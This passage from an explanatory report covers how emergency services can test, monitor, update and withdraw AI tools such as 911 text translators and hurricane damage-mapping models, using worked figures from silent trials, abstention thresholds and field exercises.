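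In medicine, shadow operation is called a silent trial. A review cited in *STEP* (2026) found 75 of them in 16 countries. They can reveal problems that tests on old cases miss, such as data that arrive too late to be useful. They also show what happens when nobody acts on a prediction. In a test reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a model listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, and officials handed out rent assistance as before. Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used homelessness services. If officials had used the list to give out assistance, nobody could have told which of these people would have needed the services without that help.

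Live texts alone would not provide enough cases in Columbus. The centre received 31,633 texts in 2024, according to WOSU. If texters needed translation as often as callers needed interpreters, about 190 texts a year would need translation across all 55 languages. The centre would therefore have to ask native speakers to write the messages they would send in various emergencies, using their own phones and usual spelling.

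During limited use, some staff can work with the tool and others without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes clinics run by the company Penda, which gave a random half of the clinicians in each clinic access to an AI adviser. The software also ran unseen for the other half, so Penda knew which alerts they would have received. Staff quickly reviewed every case in which a patient came to harm.

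The person checking must be able to recognise an error. A dispatcher who reads only English can't check a translation from Nepali, so an interpreter has to follow the conversation. Court and colleagues also suggest showing the translation to the texter, who is more likely to know some English than the dispatcher is to know Nepali. They accept that long warnings could slow an emergency conversation, but nobody has tested by how much.

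### When the system should decline to answer

Interpreters can't follow every conversation indefinitely, so wider use depends on the software declining to handle the hardest ones. Lower coverage, the share of cases the system answers, usually means fewer errors but more work for people.

In a hypothetical example, an AI translator handles 1,000 emergency conversations and gives each a confidence score. It passes conversations that score below a chosen minimum to a human interpreter, who spends ten minutes on each.

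| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Serious errors by the software | Passed to interpreters | Interpreter hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80 (8.0% of those answered) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 92% | 44 (4.8%) | 80 | 13 |
| 80% | 80% | 20 (2.5%) | 200 | 33 |
| 95% | 60% | 6 (1.0%) | 400 | 67 |

Interpreters make mistakes too. If they make a serious error in 1 percent of conversations, a minimum of 60 percent prevents about 35 errors overall and sends interpreters about two extra conversations for each error prevented. Raising the minimum from 80 to 95 percent prevents only 12 more errors and sends them about 17 extra conversations for each. Whether the increase is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad translation does compared with the interpreter's time and the texter's wait.

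The work also arrives unevenly. Suppose the centre has one interpreter, who can handle six conversations an hour. In an ordinary hour, ten people text and the software passes two of them to the interpreter. In an hour during a storm, 60 people send hurried texts and the software passes on 40 percent, or 24, which is four times the interpreter's capacity. The centre should test abstention at that load and decide in advance what to do when the queue is full. It could show the dispatcher the doubtful translation with a clear warning until the interpreter is free.

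Software trained on few examples of a dialect may translate it wrongly with high confidence. So texts in untested dialects or scripts should still go straight to an interpreter, provided the software can identify them.

Coverage can fall very low in a real disaster. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that maps damaged buildings from satellite images. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings around Black River, and the tool marked them as unknown. It found an estimated 96 percent of the visible damaged buildings. If damage was equally common under the cloud, it found only about 39 percent of all damaged buildings. Marking the hidden buildings as unknown was the right choice, because leaving them blank could have made them look undamaged.

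Lim (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, proposes a similar rule for Climate RADAR, a system that advises residents during floods and heatwaves. It would act alone only if its uncertainty and the potential harm were both below set limits and it had not used up its "safety budget". This budget caps what the system may do without approval. For example, it could alert at most 20 percent of the people at risk in the first two minutes, and an operator would have to approve a citywide siren. If any condition failed, the system would send the decision and the evidence to an operator.

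Lim tested Climate RADAR in simulations, a study with 52 people and a pilot in one city. The share of people who took the recommended action rose from 41.9 to 79.4 percent. That result supports the advice but not the escalation rule, which Lim presents as a plan for future versions. The 20 percent cap would limit the harm from a false alert, but it would also delay a correct one for most residents, which could be deadly in a flash flood.

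### Drone damage maps after hurricanes

Damage mapping from drone images has already been through several of these stages. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, a Florida state team photographed damaged areas, and researchers at Texas A&M University ran a model that labelled each building's level of damage. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) reports that the model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. In an earlier test on disasters not in its training data, its F1 score averaged 0.554 across five damage classes, compared with 0.175 for random guessing.

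*Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose speed made little difference because the images took about a day to reach the researchers. One set arrived at greatly reduced resolution because of poor wireless connections. A skilled person checked the model's labels for that set before release, and the researchers judged them invalid and withheld them. When the model later processed the full-resolution images, 82.6 percent of the labels changed, so the check worked in this case. Emergency managers also had trouble using the map files, so the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

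Managers in Florida and Pennsylvania used the results in their response, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Nobody measured whether their decisions improved. The researchers trained 91 disaster workers to use the system and received only one question about its evaluation.

The same team also mapped blocked roads. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that responders immediately inspected roads marked as damaged but largely ignored the "clear" labels. The responders named no single acceptable level of accuracy, but they tolerated more errors when the map came earlier. The researchers concluded that the road model was useful early in a disaster and took its performance as strong evidence that it would work elsewhere.

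An exercise in Florida and Missouri in May 2026 contradicted that conclusion. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the road model marked 35.3 percent of the road length as damaged when only about 5 percent was, so at most one seventh of what it flagged could have been real damage. Shadows, dark tar and road maps misaligned with the images caused false alarms. The researchers declared the road model unfit for operational use.

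The researchers called the building model mature, and Florida planned to use it in the 2026 hurricane season. The model labelled 83.4 percent of 320 buildings correctly, but only 31 of them had any damage, so labelling every building undamaged would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise was a weak test of the model on typical disaster damage. It was a better test of the whole process, in which the model took 3.5 minutes on average to assess buildings and roads but uploading the images took about an hour, even with the phone network intact.

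### Finding the errors nobody reports

Responders who inspect only flagged roads will find the false alarms but not the misses. Similarly, any service that checks only its alerts can calculate the positive predictive value but not the miss rate, which requires checking some of the cases that raised no alert.

Suppose a model flags 300 of 10,000 emergency calls, and 120 of these prove critical. The centre then reviews a random 500 of the other 9,700 calls and finds two critical ones. That suggests about 39 misses in total and a sensitivity of about 76 percent. Because the estimate of misses rests on only two cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 46 to 92 percent. The centre can learn more from the same effort by reviewing more of the calls that fell just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Hospital or fire records are better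 still if they cover every call, as the cardiac arrest registry did in Copenhagen.

Independent records can also show that a system is less accurate than it seemed. Robinson and colleagues usually check their damage maps against a person's reading of the same images, which can't reveal damage that is invisible from above. Other researchers compared the group's map of the 2023 earthquake in Turkey with the condition of health facilities on the ground. The map had a specificity of 94 percent but a sensitivity of only 43 percent, partly because the method ignored rubble that fell outside a building's outline.

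### Drift and new versions

A model can become less accurate when the cases it handles change, even if its software stays the same. This is called drift, and it can happen when a new refugee community arrives or a camera gets a new lens. A centre can notice some kinds of drift within a day by counting alerts. If a model normally flags 3 percent of 1,000 calls a day, chance alone will rarely take the daily count below 14 or above 46.

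An unusual count is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove drift. Robinson and colleagues mapped damage in Toamasina, Madagascar, after a cyclone in February 2026 and again in March. The estimated share of damaged buildings fell from 55 to 43 percent. Repairs could explain the change, but so could different images, a different area or disagreement between the two models. A steady alert count doesn't prove reliability either, because new misses and new false alarms can cancel out. The centre still needs regular random reviews.

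*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops, records participants' complaints that it was often unclear what to do once monitoring had found a problem. Participants also struggled to keep up with suppliers' frequent releases. A centre can address the first difficulty by deciding in advance who will investigate a problem, how quickly, and who may switch the system off.

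*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests that each new release, and each change to an organisation's prompts, needs its own test. The damage-mapping team replaced its building model between 2024 and 2026, so the older accuracy figures don't apply to the newer model. Updates can also disrupt testing. Downing's team couldn't try the translator on their first visit to the 911 centre because the software was being updated.

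A contract should require notice of every change and let the centre keep the old version until the new one has passed testing. The centre can then compare both on a private set of saved cases. Suppose the old translator makes serious errors in 15 of 500 messages and the new one in 12. Although its total is lower, the new version may have introduced seven errors while fixing ten. If all seven are in Somali messages, the centre should keep the old version for Somali or send those texts to an interpreter.

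### Outages and withdrawal

Staff need to know when a system has stopped working. In Copenhagen, a quarter of calls went unprocessed, so a dispatcher who saw no alert could not assume that the model had analysed the call. A simple safeguard is to send the system a test case every few minutes and show a warning on every screen if it doesn't return the right answer.

The fallback also has to work for the people who depend on the system. Columbus has kept its telephone interpreters, but they can't help a texter who has to stay silent. For those texters, the centre could keep a short list of human-translated questions, such as "Where are you?" and "Is anyone hurt?", and arrange for interpreters to read the replies. Dispatchers should practise this regularly, because a fallback they haven't used for a year may fail too.

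An agency can withdraw one part of a system and keep using the others. The damage-mapping team held back its road model but kept its building model, and a 911 centre could turn off one language. A supervisor on every shift should have the authority to do this without waiting for the supplier. Withdrawing a translator is harder when the city bought it under a contract for all its 911 equipment, so the contract should let the city drop one feature and keep the rest. A centre should also withdraw a tool that hasn't improved anything after an agreed period, even if it makes few mistakes.

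The city would then have to tell residents, since it had publicly invited them to text 911 in their own language. Anyone who still did so should get an immediate reply in that language, written by a person, explaining how to reach an interpreter.
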